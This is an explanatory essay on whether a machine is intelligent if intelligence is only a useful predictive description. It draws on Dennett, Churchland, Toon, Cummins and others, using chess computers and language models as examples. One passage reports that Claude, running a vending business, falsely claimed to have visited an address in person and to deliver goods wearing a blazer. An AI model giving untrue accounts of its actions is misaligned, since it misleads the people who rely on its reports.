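# Does a machine have intelligence if intelligence is only a useful predictive description?

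## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who play against a chess computer tend to talk about it as they would about a human opponent. When a bishop attacks the computer's queen, an onlooker may say "it wants to protect its queen". The remark is useful because anyone who accepts it can predict that the computer will move the queen away, capture the bishop or put another piece in between. Philosophers dispute whether the remark is also true, in the way that "the computer weighs four kilograms" may be true. There may be a fact about what the machine wants, or there may be only circuits, a program and a useful way of predicting the moves.

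The same doubt arises about calling the machine intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block finds it plausible that being intelligent consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states, which change in certain ways in response to one another and to sensory input. If something like that is right, a machine with no beliefs or desires has no intelligence, however well it plays. Someone who thinks that "it wants to protect its queen" is just a manner of speaking should then think the same of "it is intelligent".

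The phrase "only a useful predictive description" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that people call the machine intelligent because doing so helps them predict it, and the worry is that nothing in the machine corresponds to the description. It can also mean that the machine itself is the description. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins as a system for predicting what people will write next. That makes it a predictive model of intelligent people, and the worry is that a model of something intelligent need not be intelligent itself.

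Either worry can arise without the other. A traditional chess program that searches through millions of positions doesn't model any person, so only the worry about our way of talking applies to it. An early, weak language model that produces rambling text does model human writing, but ascribing beliefs to it isn't useful.

The two readings also need different arguments. If the description is one we apply to the machine, the issue is what makes a claim about beliefs and desires true. The answer applies to human beings too, since people predict one another by the same method. If talk of beliefs and desires is only a predictive device, people have no better claim to intelligence than the computer does, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them. If the machine is itself the description, the issue is which properties of a thing a good enough model of it shares. The answer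 does not affect whether human beings are intelligent, and it depends partly on what training builds into the model, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Philosophers call beliefs, intentions, desires and fears intentional states, meaning mental states that are about something. The term owes its modern use to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and has little to do with doing things on purpose. Intentional states differ from properties such as weight or temperature in two ways. They can be about things that do not exist, as when a chess player fears a trap that her opponent never set. They also depend on how one describes their object. A player may believe that her queen is on d4 without believing that the oldest piece in the set is on d4, even if the queen is the oldest piece. The queen's weight is the same under either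 description.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a chess computer to describe three "stances", or strategies for predicting its moves.

The physical stance predicts a machine's behavior from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict every move this way by tracing the incoming energy through the circuits until a reply is printed. But a computer has far more relevant physical variables than anyone could calculate with, and Dennett thought the attempt pointless. People mostly keep this stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a computer that nobody has plugged in. It is, however, the only stance from which one can foresee a malfunction. Because it assumes nothing about what the machine is for, it fails only when the predictor has the physical facts or the laws wrong, or miscalculates.

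A predictor who takes the design stance ignores the machine's materials and relies on knowing how its designers meant it to work. Someone who had the program could work out the reply to any move by following its instructions by hand. The predictor can choose the level of detail, treating the machine as an arrangement of transistors and switches, or of multipliers and dividers, or of parts that generate strategies and parts that test their consequences. This takes much less work than predicting from physics. But the predictor has to know the design, and the prediction fails whenever a part breaks. Dennett added that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

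That leaves the opponent with the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent. The opponent ascribes goals to it (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), considers its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has, and then works out its most rational move. That information may include facts about the opponent. If the program has registered that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead, for example, a different move may be best.

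This stance requires little beyond a knowledge of chess, but it is the riskiest of the stances. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction false even when nothing has broken. The predictor may also be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or the position may have no single best move. Finally, the predictor may play worse than the machine, which was an occasional problem in 1971 and is normal now that chess programs beat every human player. A spectator today can confidently predict that the program will protect its queen and win, but have very little idea which moves it will make.

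Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. Dennett thought it misplaced to keep doubting whether the computer *really* has beliefs. He had defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that definition leaves open whether the ascriptions are true. The predictions are the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its information store.

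This does not quite answer the doubter, who could accept that the doubt makes no difference to the calculation and still have the doubt. Replacing "belief" with "information" does not get rid of intentional states either, as Dennett pointed out. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read possesses the information in it in one sense, but not in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. The chess computer has to possess its information in a way that resembles believing it.

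The intentional stance also works for living things. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat on its left and cheese on its right can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its nervous system. Dennett held that we predict people's everyday behaviour the same way. We assume they are rational, and when they do something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear or didn't know something before we doubt their rationality. He would have extended the method to the inhabitants of a distant planet, provided natural selection had shaped them, because selection gives us reason to expect behaviour that suits their needs.

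### Whether a successful prediction states a fact

Philosophers have given several answers to the question that Dennett's definition left open. Realism about mental states is the view that there are facts about what a system believes and wants, whether or not describing it that way is useful. A realist may think that the chess computer wants to protect its queen or that it wants nothing at all, but either way thinks the question has a correct answer. Instrumentalism is the view that ascribing mental states is a tool for prediction and need not describe anything real. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist in people or machines, and that a better science will drop these concepts, as chemists dropped phlogiston.

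Instrumentalists and eliminativists can agree that beliefs and desires don't exist but disagree about whether we can stop talking about them. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, but that the vocabulary is "practically indispensable". Eliminativists instead expect science to make the vocabulary dispensable. Dennett's own position is harder to place because he also argued that a pattern is real if it supports good enough predictions.

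Another of Dennett's chess stories shows what separates the realist from the instrumentalist in practice. He had heard the designer of one chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." As a prediction the complaint was excellent, because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Nothing in the rival program, however, amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early. Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, took up the case and described several machines that would all earn the same complaint:

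- A program might have a rule that makes it adopt, in circumstances that happen to arise early in the game, the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece, which at that point is the queen.
- A program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, and the queen will come out too soon.
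- A program might try to seize the centre of the board with poor tactics that good opponents exploit to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that the goal in this case belongs to the opponent.

These machines are much the same to a player who only wants to win, but Cummins wants to tell them apart. He allows talk of belief or knowledge only where the system contains a representation of the matter, can use it as a premise in reasoning and can assess it against evidence. By that standard, a machine that brings out its queen because of its scoring rule, or because its opponents lure the queen out, has no belief about when queens should move. The description "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the machine's moves, but for Cummins it is false. For an instrumentalist, the differences Cummins finds in how the machines are built are interesting but don't make the description false,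 because it makes no claim about how they are built.

### How developers train a language model

A language model raises both worries, and how it is made helps explain why. It is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

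The developers start the network with random numbers, so its first predictions are worthless. They then run it over a huge amount of human writing and compare its probabilities at each point with the token the writer used. Suppose a sentence begins "She moved her queen out of" and the next word is "danger". The penalty for each prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right token. If it gave "danger" a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3; at 1/2, the penalty is 1. An automatic procedure then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats, over trillions of tokens for the largest models. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about chess. If the network picks up any of these, it does so because they lower the penalty.

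To generate text with this predictor, a simple program chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. At this stage, the system just continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because people often write questions in lists.

Developers therefore train it further. They give it examples of helpful answers to imitate. They have people or other models compare its answers, and they adjust the numbers to make the preferred kind more likely. They also set it problems in mathematics or programming whose solutions a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. These later stages matter to the second reading because they change what the system is trained to produce. A system that has only learned to predict text is a model of what people write, so the phrase "a predictive model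 of intelligent people" fits it well. Later training aims partly for answers that raters prefer or that solve the problem, whether or not any person would have written them.

The first reading also applies to language models, whose users take the intentional stance all the time ("it thinks I mean Paris in Texas"). These users have fewer alternatives than Dennett's chess player had. The developers designed the training procedure, but they did not assign a function to each of the billions of numbers it produced, so a user taking the design stance has less information to predict from than with a program that someone wrote line by line.

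### Turing's test, and what "intelligent" means here

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced that question with a game. He argued that relying on the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

In Turing's original version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and give typed answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to make the interrogator confuse the two of them, and the woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the now-familiar form of the Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is the machine.

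Typed answers keep appearance and voice out of Turing's test and let the interrogator ask about almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, which the respondent declines, and a chess problem, which the respondent solves in fifteen seconds. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. Fast, accurate arithmetic would give a machine away, but this answer takes about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error.

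Turing saw that a machine might fail the imitation game even though it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking was very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong but replied that it need not trouble anybody if some machine does play the game well. On this understanding, a pass counts for a great deal, but a failure counts for rather little because the machine may still think in its own way. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders had used largely experimental methods and could not satisfactorily describe how the machines operate, which fairly describes language models.

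The Turing test concerns only what a machine would reply. Using it does not commit anyone to instrumentalism, because a realist can treat good replies as evidence of something inside the machine, as a doctor treats a high temperature as evidence of infection. A stronger claim is that being intelligent consists only in doing well on the test. Block rejects this claim, arguing that two systems could behave exactly alike even if only one of them were intelligent.

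Block also notes that "intelligent" in this debate means something like having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else. Whether a chess program thinks is as open a question after it beats the world champion as it was before, and a person who loses every game still plainly thinks. Psychologists designed intelligence tests to rank people, who were never in doubt as thinkers, so a machine's high score doesn't show that it can think or reason without some further argument.

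Consciousness is a separate matter. A system is conscious if it has experiences, if there is something it is like for it to feel pain or see red. Dennett took the intentional stance towards the chess computer without regard to whether it was conscious, and he did not claim that this was the same attitude people take towards a creature they believe to be conscious and rational. Unlike any person or animal, the computer was a machine for playing chess, and he described its rationality as "pinched and artificial". Some philosophers hold that nothing can truly think about anything unless it is conscious, so for them the question of intelligence depends on the question of consciousness. Without that premise, one can ask whether a machine has intelligence and leave open whether it feels anything.

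## The view that intelligence is only a useful way of talking

Some philosophers doubt that even a human chess player really wants to win. People who doubt that the chess computer really wants to protect its queen usually take its human opponent's desire to win for granted. The philosophers' arguments are mostly about people, but they are also relevant to machines.

### Churchland's case against beliefs

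Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and fears is an empirical theory, which he called folk psychology. It has laws, though people seldom state them. For example, someone who hopes that something is true, and then discovers that it is, will be pleased. Someone who believes that $p$, and that if $p$ then $q$, will also believe that $q$, barring confusion or distraction.

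Churchland thought the laws of folk psychology have the same structure as those of physics. A physicist describes a body by relating it to a number, as in "has a mass of $m$", and connects such descriptions by arithmetic. For example, a body of mass $m$ under a net force $f$ accelerates at $f/m$. Folk psychology relates a person to a proposition, as in "believes that $p$", and connects such descriptions by logic.

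Churchland thought folk psychology is a theory, and probably a false one. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it is now used to explain less than it once was, when people explained the wind and the sea by their anger. It also shows no sign of fitting together with neuroscience, which fits well with biology and chemistry. He compared it to alchemy in the years when chemistry was taking shape. He firmly concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

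Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Few people expected talk of beliefs to explain sleep, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that it is false. Learning is a harder case, because if it consists in storing and manipulating beliefs, it is difficult to see how an infant learns to have beliefs in the first place.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, called the expectation that neuroscience will replace folk psychology a hunch. He agreed that neuroscience could in principle predict much that folk psychology misses. But predicting behavior by following the brain in enough detail may take so much work that nobody would give up folk psychology, which is easier to use.

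Churchland denied that beliefs exist, but not that intelligence does. He imagined an alchemist who rescues the theory that a spirit called mercury makes metals shine and melt. The alchemist redefines "ensouled by mercury" as being in whatever state makes a substance shine and melt, and by that standard alchemists could already make gold. Churchland suspected that trying to build intelligence by reproducing its outward signs might be a similar mistake. Yet he expected real artificial intelligence to arrive eventually, just as nuclear physicists have made real gold.

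Block suggests that intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires. If he is right, and Churchland is right that there are no beliefs, then nobody is intelligent. Churchland would reject Block's suggestion rather than accept that conclusion. He thinks a better science will describe intelligence in other terms, and that a machine may have it or lack it regardless of what we find it useful to say about the machine's beliefs.

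### Rorty and the eyes of the beholders

Dennett attributes to the American philosopher Richard Rorty the different view that the pattern people find in one another's behaviour exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett suggests that Rorty might say folk psychology appears to succeed because everyone uses it and people encourage one another to think that it works.

Dennett replied that we sometimes have to explain a description's success by its accuracy. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrology's adherents also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

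The chess computer makes the reply stronger. Two people who share a way of talking may adjust their behaviour to suit it, and may be generous in judging whether a prediction came true. The computer doesn't adjust its moves to suit how people talk, and anyone can check whether its queen left the threatened square. If predictions of this kind keep succeeding, agreement among the onlookers can't be the whole explanation.

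### Belief as make-believe

Mental fictionalism keeps our everyday vocabulary for the mind but treats it as a useful pretence. *Mental fictionalism* (Wallace, 2022) presents the view as an option for people who find the arguments for eliminativism fairly persuasive but cannot accept that everything we say about beliefs is a mistake.

In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Adam Toon explains the idea with the example of saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker pretends that there is a huge boot in the Mediterranean, and in doing so makes a true claim about where Crotone is. Toon thinks that "John believes that planes can fly" works the same way. By pretending that John has a certain state inside his head, the speaker says something true about John and his behaviour.

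Behaviourists tried to translate such remarks into plain statements about what John would do. They failed because what John does depends on everything else he believes and wants. A man who wants to go to Madrid may board a plane, take a ferry because he is afraid of flying, or leaf sadly through a brochure because he thinks he cannot afford the trip. Toon doesn't need a translation, because many good metaphors can't be translated into plain statements.

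In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon adds that such metaphors can fit more or less well. We treat a man's memory as if it were a notebook inside him. If the notebook lists the train's departure as 12.03, he will hurry to the platform at 12.02 and answer "12.03" when asked. A dog that knows its way home fits the metaphor less well, because it can act on the notebook but cannot read it out. A chatbot without access to other software can read out the entry but cannot act on it.

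Toon tentatively offers fictionalism as an account of what people already mean, not what they should mean, so evidence about how people talk to machines could count against it. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes ironic ascriptions, like those we make to characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which we would sincerely stand by. He argues that treating a machine's mind as make-believe is psychologically unstable when developers have designed the machine to seem human. Companion apps such as Replika use the first person, emotional language and techniques for building a relationship. Unlike the reader of a novel, a user who wants to keep up the pretence therefore has to keep suppressing the social reactions that the designers set out to provoke.

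Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. The survey covered consciousness, not beliefs and desires, and it did not test whether people can sustain a pretence. Still, it suggests that many users are not pretending. If so, Toon's account doesn't describe them, though someone could recommend fictionalism as an attitude they ought to take. The survey also doesn't show that the users' beliefs are true.

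### Existing without being real

A common complaint against eliminativism is that one apparently cannot believe that there are no beliefs. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko tries to avoid this paradox in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). Zawidzki explains and replies to his proposal in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*.

Posłajko distinguishes existing from being real. In his view, any collection of things defines a property that exists, even an arbitrary collection such as all teapots and all Tuesdays, but only the properties that our best science needs are real. In his "minimal non-realism", beliefs exist but are not real, because belief is not a natural kind. A natural kind is roughly a category that supports reliable and surprising generalisations, as "gold" does. Posłajko points out that psychologists have no agreed criteria for detecting beliefs and use the word for several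 different purposes, so it may refer to several unrelated mechanisms.

Zawidzki replies that the category of belief may work well for ordinary people even if psychologists cannot agree on it. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away must keep track of what the suspect believes, and the trick would be hard to explain if belief supported no generalisations. Economists similarly rely on the category of money, even though what counts as money depends on what people think and want.

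Zawidzki also argues that something other than a brain mechanism could unify the category of belief. One possibility, from Dennett, is natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that behave as a rational agent would. Another, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is social. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people hold her to it, which makes her more predictable. Zawidzki admits that both proposals change the everyday concept of belief, but he thinks any systematic account would.

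Neither proposal excludes machines in principle. Zawidzki says that programmers' work explains why the intentional stance works with a chess computer, much as natural selection explains why it works with animals. On the social proposal, much would depend on whether people hold a machine to what it has said and whether doing so affects what it says next.

### Why the view treats people and machines alike

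Suppose that an instrumentalist is right and that usefulness is all that ascriptions of belief have in their favour. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Dennett and Rorty to apply this thought to language models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody observes another person's beliefs and desires. We observe behaviour and ascribe the states.
2. We are entitled to ascribe them because doing so helps us. If we suppose that a running man wants to catch the bus, we can predict that he will wave to the driver.
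3. The ascription needs no further support, such as the discovery of a matching item in his brain.
4. Ascribing beliefs and desires to some machines helps us in the same way.
5. To that extent, the ascriptions to the machine are in as good order as the ascriptions to the man.

An instrumentalist thinks that talk about beliefs is just a useful device, whether the beliefs are a machine's or our own. As the argument above shows, this view therefore can't support the common claim that a machine only seems intelligent whereas we really are. Anyone who wants to keep that contrast has to reject step 3 for people and say what people have beyond being predictable. It might be the right inner workings, consciousness, or thoughts whose meaning nobody else gave them. Any of these might be the relevant difference, but anyone who appeals to one is a realist about human minds.

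Churchland thought that introspection cannot show that we have beliefs. In his view, a person looking inward applies a theory she has already learned, and she may be as mistaken as the people who looked up and were certain they saw the heavens turning.

A better objection is that van Dijk and colleagues overstate the first step when they call mental states inaccessible in principle from the outside. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity, and a realist such as Cummins would say that their findings bear on whether the machine believes anything. Instrumentalists can accept those findings and still deny that ascribing beliefs to the machine depends on them.

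The fourth step also has to be justified separately for each ascription. Shevlin describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and said that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who relied on that stated intention to predict a delivery would have been wrong, so by the instrumentalist's own standard it was a bad ascription. Human behaviour also gives us more evidence, including gestures and tone of voice, as van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge. Instrumentalists can therefore say that belief-talk works better for people than for a particular machine, but for them the difference is only one of degree.

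### Whether success without beliefs would be a coincidence

Jerry Fodor argued that we can predict what people do from their beliefs and desires because these are real structures in the brain that cause behavior. Otherwise, he thought, the success of these predictions would be an extraordinary coincidence. Shevlin notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to language models, since users can often predict a chatbot's answer by supposing that it wants to be helpful.

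Posłajko replies that people may predict one another well for reasons other than folk psychology. Alchemists, for example, had some control over metals, but Churchland credits this more to practical skills that apprentices learned from masters than to alchemical theory. The reply works best for routine dealings, where habit may be enough. It is less convincing for the detective, whose plan depends on what the suspect falsely believes.

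A fictionalist can give a better answer by granting that something real explains the predictive success but denying that it has to be a belief. Toon accepts that people's behaviour has real patterns and thinks our metaphors pick them out. Cummins's chess programs show how this can happen in a machine, since "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the behaviour of several programs that contain no such thought. The objection therefore works against someone who thinks the pattern exists only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't establish that the cause of the success has the form of a belief.

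A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing will talk about being excited or tired because people do. Shevlin points out that since training already explains these remarks, it would be an odd coincidence if they were also true. This counts against the realist, but Shevlin applies it only to what models say about their own states, so it leaves open whether we need beliefs and goals to explain their other behaviour.

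### Who interprets the interpreter?

Another objection is that the view presupposes what it denies. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a believer and wants to predict it, both of which are intentional states. If that person's desire to predict it is only a useful description, someone else must find the description useful, and that second person's states need an interpreter too. The regress either never ends or stops at someone who has beliefs and desires without needing an interpreter.

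In *Instrumental Intentionality*, Lynne Rudder Baker argued that Dennett could not combine an instrumentalist account of attitudes such as belief with thoroughgoing physicalism, because his official theory conflicts with how he uses its key concepts. She concluded that instrumentalists must still hold either that beliefs are scientifically acceptable or that all ascriptions of belief are false.

Fictionalists face their own version of this problem, the subject of Joyce's *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*. Pretending is a mental state, so if mental states are fictions, it seems that nobody can really be pretending. Toon replies that fictionalists reject only representations inside the head. They can accept public ones, such as speech and writing, and explain their meaning by shared practices. A community gives a screwdriver a proper use by correcting people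 who misuse it, and it can give a sound or a mark a proper use in the same way. Pretending would then be something people do with words, without needing an inner representation. Toon only sketches how meaning could arise this way. He also can't rely on the common idea that words get their meaning from what speakers intend, because he explains many intentions partly by what people say.

A simpler reply is that a system can be predictable even when nobody is predicting it. By Dennett's definition, a chess computer playing in an empty room is still an intentional system. Toon similarly holds that a person would have the same mental states if nobody else were around to notice the behaviour. Having a belief then doesn't require an actual interpreter, so the series of interpreters never starts. But this reply creates a problem for anyone who said that beliefs are *only* a way of talking, because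 whether the predictions would succeed is now a fact about the computer, and it would remain one even if people had never found a use for it.

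## The view that a pattern which predicts is a real pattern

If a chess computer would be predictable even with nobody there to observe it, something about the computer must make it predictable. Dennett thought that this kind of fact makes beliefs and desires real in a modest sense, but he had trouble naming his view. In the late 1970s he began to call it instrumentalism, a word that suggests beliefs are convenient fictions, and by 1988 he was calling the choice "a tactical error". He explained that he was a sort of realist, but one who did not expect neuroscientists to find beliefs in the brain as separate working parts.

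Critics replied that no such intermediate view is possible. They argued that either the brain contains states that work roughly as we suppose beliefs to work, in which case realism is right without qualification, or it doesn't, in which case there are no beliefs. They added that predictive success can't change this, because discredited theories usually predicted something too. Dennett wrote *Real Patterns* to defend the intermediate view. He hoped to show only that it is quite possibly right about beliefs, by arguing that a parallel view is demonstrably right about some simpler things.

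### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Working out where a loaded lorry's centre of gravity lies helps predict whether the lorry will tip over. But the centre of gravity is a mathematical point, which may lie in empty air, and it can't be found by taking the lorry apart.

Two philosophers criticised the comparison with centres of gravity for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, since the earth and the moon do not really attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske thought that they are obviously real, because although the earth pulls on every part of the moon, the resultant of those pulls acts through a point.

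Dennett replied that we should not spend long on whether abstract objects exist in general, because if they do, worthless ones exist too. He invented "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he had ever lost, which has the same metaphysical standing as a centre of gravity. Yet scientists take centres of gravity seriously and would ignore the sock centre, because only centres of gravity help describe real forces. On this view, someone who wonders whether beliefs are real should find out which of the two they resemble.

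### The test with 900 dots

To say more exactly what makes an abstract object a good one, Dennett used six printed rectangles he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also added random noise, in amounts that varied between frames. In one frame the bars are almost perfect. In others, with 25% noise, they are ragged but easy to see. In the last frame the noise has destroyed them, and nobody could tell the result from a random scatter.

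Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. She can list each dot in order as black or white. This list, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. If she has noticed the bars, she can instead send the rule for printing them and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when nothing much shorter than the series will specify it.

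Dennett did not calculate how long the descriptions would be, but suppose that the rule for the bars takes 50 bits and that noise flips a share $p$ of the 900 dots. The sender then has to specify which dots break the rule. Each dot takes $-\log_2$ of the probability of its state, flipped or not, which is the same quantity that developers use as the penalty when they train a language model. At 1% noise, each of the nine flipped dots takes about 6.64 bits and each of the other 891 takes about 0.0145 bits, for a total of about 73 bits. For any $p$, the whole message takes about $50 + 900\,H(p)$ bits, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per dot.

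| Share of dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule | Saving over 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | none (50 bits longer) |

A rule that is wrong about a quarter of the dots still shortens the message. On these assumptions, it stops shortening the message when noise flips about 36% of the dots. At 50%, the rule is no better than a coin toss, and stating it adds 50 bits to the message. Dennett held that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise, so he did not think his last frame still contained undetectable bars, even though the same program printed it.

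A faint regularity may also need more data before it counts as a pattern. At 40% noise, the message for 900 dots takes 924 bits instead of 900, so the frame has no pattern by this test. A frame ten times the size, with the same rule and proportion of noise, would take about 8,790 bits instead of 9,000, so it would have one. If the same holds for behaviour, a chess program's tendency to move its queen early may be undetectable in one game but clear over a hundred.

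Dennett requires a code to work for every possible frame. Otherwise, the sender and her friend could cheat by agreeing to call a certain frame "F" and then transmitting it with a single letter. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a code that names them all would need names up to 900 bits long.

The test has a practical limit because the length of the shortest description is not computable (Gładziejewski, 2025, *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*). Finding a short description shows that there is a pattern, but failing to find one does not show that there is none. Researchers therefore calculate the length of a particular description plus the length of the corrections it needs, and prefer the description with the smallest total.

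Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, not counting the bits needed for the word "repeat". Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. He does not mention the best description, repeating 01101110 twice, which takes 8 bits and gets nothing wrong.

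### A chess player made of cells

Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend the argument from bars of dots to beliefs. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick of time, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off.

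That rule is the entire physics of the Life world. Nothing in that world is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule patiently can predict exactly how any arrangement of cells will change.

Five cells in a certain shape form a "glider", which returns to the same shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, an "eater", can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No cell moves, but someone who talks about moving gliders can predict what will happen without calculating each cell's state. Her predictions have a small risk of being wrong, because stray debris can break a glider.

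Mathematicians have proved that one could use such parts to build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about $10^{13}$ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy galaxy from far enough away to see all of it.

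Suppose this machine is playing chess against itself and someone wants to know what it will do next. To predict this by applying the rule, she would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or about $10^{18}$ small calculations. If she realises that it is playing chess, she can make the prediction in her head by looking at the position, deciding what White's best move is, and working out which stream of gliders stands for that move. She may be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine in the middle of the game.

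The Life example suggests that ignorance of a machine's mechanism isn't our only reason to speak of its goals. The onlooker knows the physics completely from the start, but she still learns something she could easily have missed when she recognises the chess player. Dennett thought that such descriptions spare us just as much calculation in our own world. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick comes towards him, but nobody will ever predict this by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from there to his muscles.

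The Life example differs from brains and language models in that somebody wrote the chess program, which explains why a chess description fits. Dennett addressed this by printing another set of frames in a different way. He began with black dots scattered loosely around five vertical lines. He then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave all the dots in it whichever colour was in the majority there. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step contained a rule for printing bars.

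Dennett thought that rational behaviour may arise in a similar way, because natural selection and learning favour systems that behave sensibly. The principles of good reasoning would then not be written down in the brain, just as the principles of aerodynamics are not written down in a bird's wing. Fodor disagreed. He thought the pattern we see in people's behaviour was the noisy effect of a cleaner pattern inside their heads.

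### Two good interpretations of the same person

Dennett's test allows the same data to contain more than one real pattern. He imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong and chooses his odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he spends far less time calculating, places more bets and makes just as much money.

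In the dots example, a 50-bit rule that gets about 25% of the 900 dots wrong takes 780 bits in total, including its exceptions. The exceptions to a rule that gets about 5% wrong take about 258 bits, so if that rule takes 522 bits to state, its total is also 780. Description length then gives no reason to choose between the two rules.

Dennett next supposes that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but simplify them in different ways. They usually make the same predictions, and both attribute the failures to noise. Sometimes their predictions differ, and either man may turn out to be right.

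Eventually Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett says that even if she does, Brown need not have understood her better, although it seems obvious that he did. Jones allowed for mistakes all along, and treating this as one of them is no more evasive than Brown's doing the same when he wrongly expected her to order the steak. If both schemes predict well over the long run, and neither man can learn from his failures how to improve, there may be no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs.

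An obvious response is that a close enough look at Ella just before she acted would have shown that Brown was right. Dennett agrees that the evidence would favor Brown in the last moments, and that a detailed enough examination might have revealed the outcome earlier. But that examination would mean giving up the intentional stance to study her brain, and the details that determined her act would not have shown which overall interpretation was better.

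Donald Davidson also thought that several interpretations can fit one person, but he did not see this as a threat to realism. He compared the interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett thought the comparison was misleading because Brown and Jones have to make different bets, while people who use different temperature scales never have to bet differently on the weather.

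Dennett did not think that every interpretation is acceptable. If Brown insisted that Ella never believed the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then had to invent a further story to explain that mistake, we would be right to dismiss his interpretation. Dennett argued that a case like Ella's is possible, and that we should not assume that more evidence will always decide between rival interpretations, but he did not show that any actual person fits the case.

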